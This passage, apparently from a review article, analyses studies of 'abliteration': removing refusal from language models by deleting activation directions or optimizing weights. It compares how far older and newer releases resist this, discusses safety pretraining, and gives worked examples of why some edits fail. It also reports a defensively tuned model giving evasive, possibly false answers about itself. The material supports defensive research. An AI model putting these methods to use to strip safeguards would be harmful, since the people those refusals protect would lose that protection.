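Developers might also be making refusal harder to remove without adding a specific defence. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), Richard Young tested this by comparing five pairs of older and newer releases. Young removed refusal from each model in several ways, with the same limit on how much each edit could change the model's answers to harmless prompts. An automated judge then counted refusals of 972 harmful requests.

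The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's. Three or four of the methods delete directions, while the other adjusts the weights by optimization without first estimating a direction.

| Older → newer release | Unedited | After deleting directions (average) | After the optimized edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
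| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

*Differences in percentage points, from Young.*

After direction-based removal, refusal in the newer models ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher than in the older ones. Young had predicted an increase for every pair and method, but only the small Qwen pair showed an increase with every method. In the OLMo pair, the newer model kept 14 to 61 points more refusal than the older one, depending on which of the three direction-based methods was used, and slightly less after the optimized edit.

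Some of the increases in refusal after the edit reflect higher refusal before it. The newer Qwen 27B's refusal rate was 13 points higher than its predecessor's before the edit and 11 points higher afterwards, so it was no better at resisting the edit. The newer Mistral's rate was 18 points higher before the edit and no higher afterwards. OLMo shows greater resistance most clearly, because its two releases refused at almost the same rate before the edit.

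The differences are also very noisy. Young edited each of the larger models only once per method, and repeated runs on the small pair suggest a typical error of about nine points for one edited model. The average OLMo increase was the only raw change within a pair that clearly exceeded this noise under both of Young's ways of modelling it. Gemma's increase also depended on the choice of requests, since it came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. The newer model kept 49 points more refusal on those requests but 7 points less on the public test sets.

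An edit can also fail on a newer model for reasons unrelated to the model's safety training. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale the output of each attention step and small network before adding it to the residual stream. Weight orthogonalization makes that output orthogonal to the refusal direction, but rescaling can undo this. With r = (0.6, 0.8), the vector (0.8, −0.6) has no component along r. If rescaling doubles the first entry, the result is (1.6, −0.6), whose component along r is 0.48.

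When Young corrected one method for this rescaling, refusal fell by 20 points in the newer Gemma and 4 points in the older one. The same correction narrowed the gap between OLMo releases only from 61 to 57 points, so rescaling explains little of that gap.

An attacker could reduce refusal further than these tests did. Young also tested eight edited models that other people had published, and four of them refused less than Young's best edit of the same model. For the newer OLMo, for example, the refusal rate was 0.7% in the published edit and 10.8% in Young's. These four models had changed more on harmless prompts than Young's best edits, but their average scores on capability tests stayed within a point of the originals' scores.

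### Safety built in during pretraining

Safety pretraining changes the text a model is first trained on, which might make safe behaviour harder to separate from the rest of what it has learned. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues tested this in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), using six versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

One version was trained on unfiltered text and another only on text that a classifier had rated safe. A third was trained on the safe text plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones. A fourth added tags marking harmful content to the third version's data, a fifth added example refusals instead, and the last added both.

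The researchers deleted one direction from each version's activations and tested each version on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Refusal fell least in the version with every ingredient. The version with rewritten passages but no tags or example refusals had the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts before the edit, but complied with many of them afterwards. A high refusal rate before an edit is therefore weak evidence that a model will still refuse afterwards.

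Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several ingredients spreads safety signals more widely through the model, but they did not measure how many directions carried refusal. They also call training on refusals alone fragile, although none of the six versions had refusals as its only safety ingredient. The paper gives no error bars, and with 50 harmful prompts, a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

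The attack may also have been weak. As the paper describes it, the researchers subtracted each class's own average from its activations before finding the direction of greatest variation, which removes the difference between the averages. For example, if harmful requests produce (5, 1) and (5, −1) and harmless ones produce (0, 1) and (0, −1), both classes become (0, 1) and (0, −1) after the subtraction. The method then finds the direction (0, 1), although only the first entry distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

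The edit reduced refusals in several models, so the directions it found had some bearing on refusal. But where refusal survived, the attack may just have failed to find the right direction. The study suggests that safety pretraining helps, but a stronger attack on the same six versions would be a better test.

### What such comparisons could show about honesty

None of these studies measured honesty, but some defences may affect it. After abliteration-resistant tuning, Llama-3.2 1B answered at least 163 of 500 harmful requests with evasions such as "I'm not sure what you're asking me to do". One of these requests was plainly for instructions on hacking a corporate network. Such replies count as safe on a harm score. If the model did represent what the request meant, it would be making a false statement about itself.

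When Brugere and colleagues asked the model to continue or repeated the request, it gave the same evasion word for word in 159 of the 163 cases, which looks more like damage than a deliberate lie.

A benchmark for honesty would need a composite score for the same reason this one did. If it counted only lies, a broken model that answers nothing would get a perfect score.

Comparing the honesty of successive releases would also require an unedited baseline for each model. If an edit raised an older model's rate of lying under pressure from 20% to 50% and a newer one's from 40% to 60%, the newer model would lie more after the edit even though the edit changed it less. Someone who measured only the edited models would wrongly conclude that the newer one's honesty was easier to remove.

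Hiding an honesty direction could hinder the developer as well as the attacker. Herbster and colleagues used such a direction to make models more honest, and a defence that distorts an attacker's estimate of it could also distort the developer's. A developer who planted a decoy would know where it was and could allow for it, but INSEP might be harder to work around. Harmful and harmless requests remained easy to tell apart in INSEP's models, so a probe for lying might still work after similar training on honesty, but steering along the difference in means might not.
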